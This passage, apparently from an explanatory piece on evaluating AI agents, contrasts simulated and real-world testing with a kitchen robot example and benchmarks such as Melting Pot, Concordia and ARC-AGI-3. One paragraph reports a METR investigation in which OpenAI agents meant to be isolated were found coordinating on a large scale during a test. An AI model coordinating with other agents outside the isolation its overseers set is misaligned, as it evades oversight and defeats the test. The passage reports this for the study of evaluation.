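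The robot may fail in a real kitchen even if the simulation did not overstate its ability. For example, it may carry plates well but fail because the lights dazzle its camera. Giving it the plate's true position, as Hu and colleagues gave their models correct prerequisites, would show whether the problem is its camera or its carrying.

Observers can also miss an ability if the simulation never gives the agent a reason to use it. Leibo and colleagues left communication in language out of the original Melting Pot, so its scores don't show whether an agent could talk a stranger into cooperating. Agents in Concordia had to persuade others, but only through text, so they couldn't use gestures or tone of voice. ARC Prize cautions that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

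Agents may find opportunities that a test's designers did not intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation for METR of a case in which behaviour during a test revealed that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another were coordinating on a large scale.

A supervised trial in the real setting can show which opportunities the simulation lacked. Suppose a week in the flat produces 40 kinds of situation, from wet plates to a visiting dog, and the simulator contained only 25 of them. The abilities that the other 15 require should stay marked "untested" until the robot has had a chance to try them.
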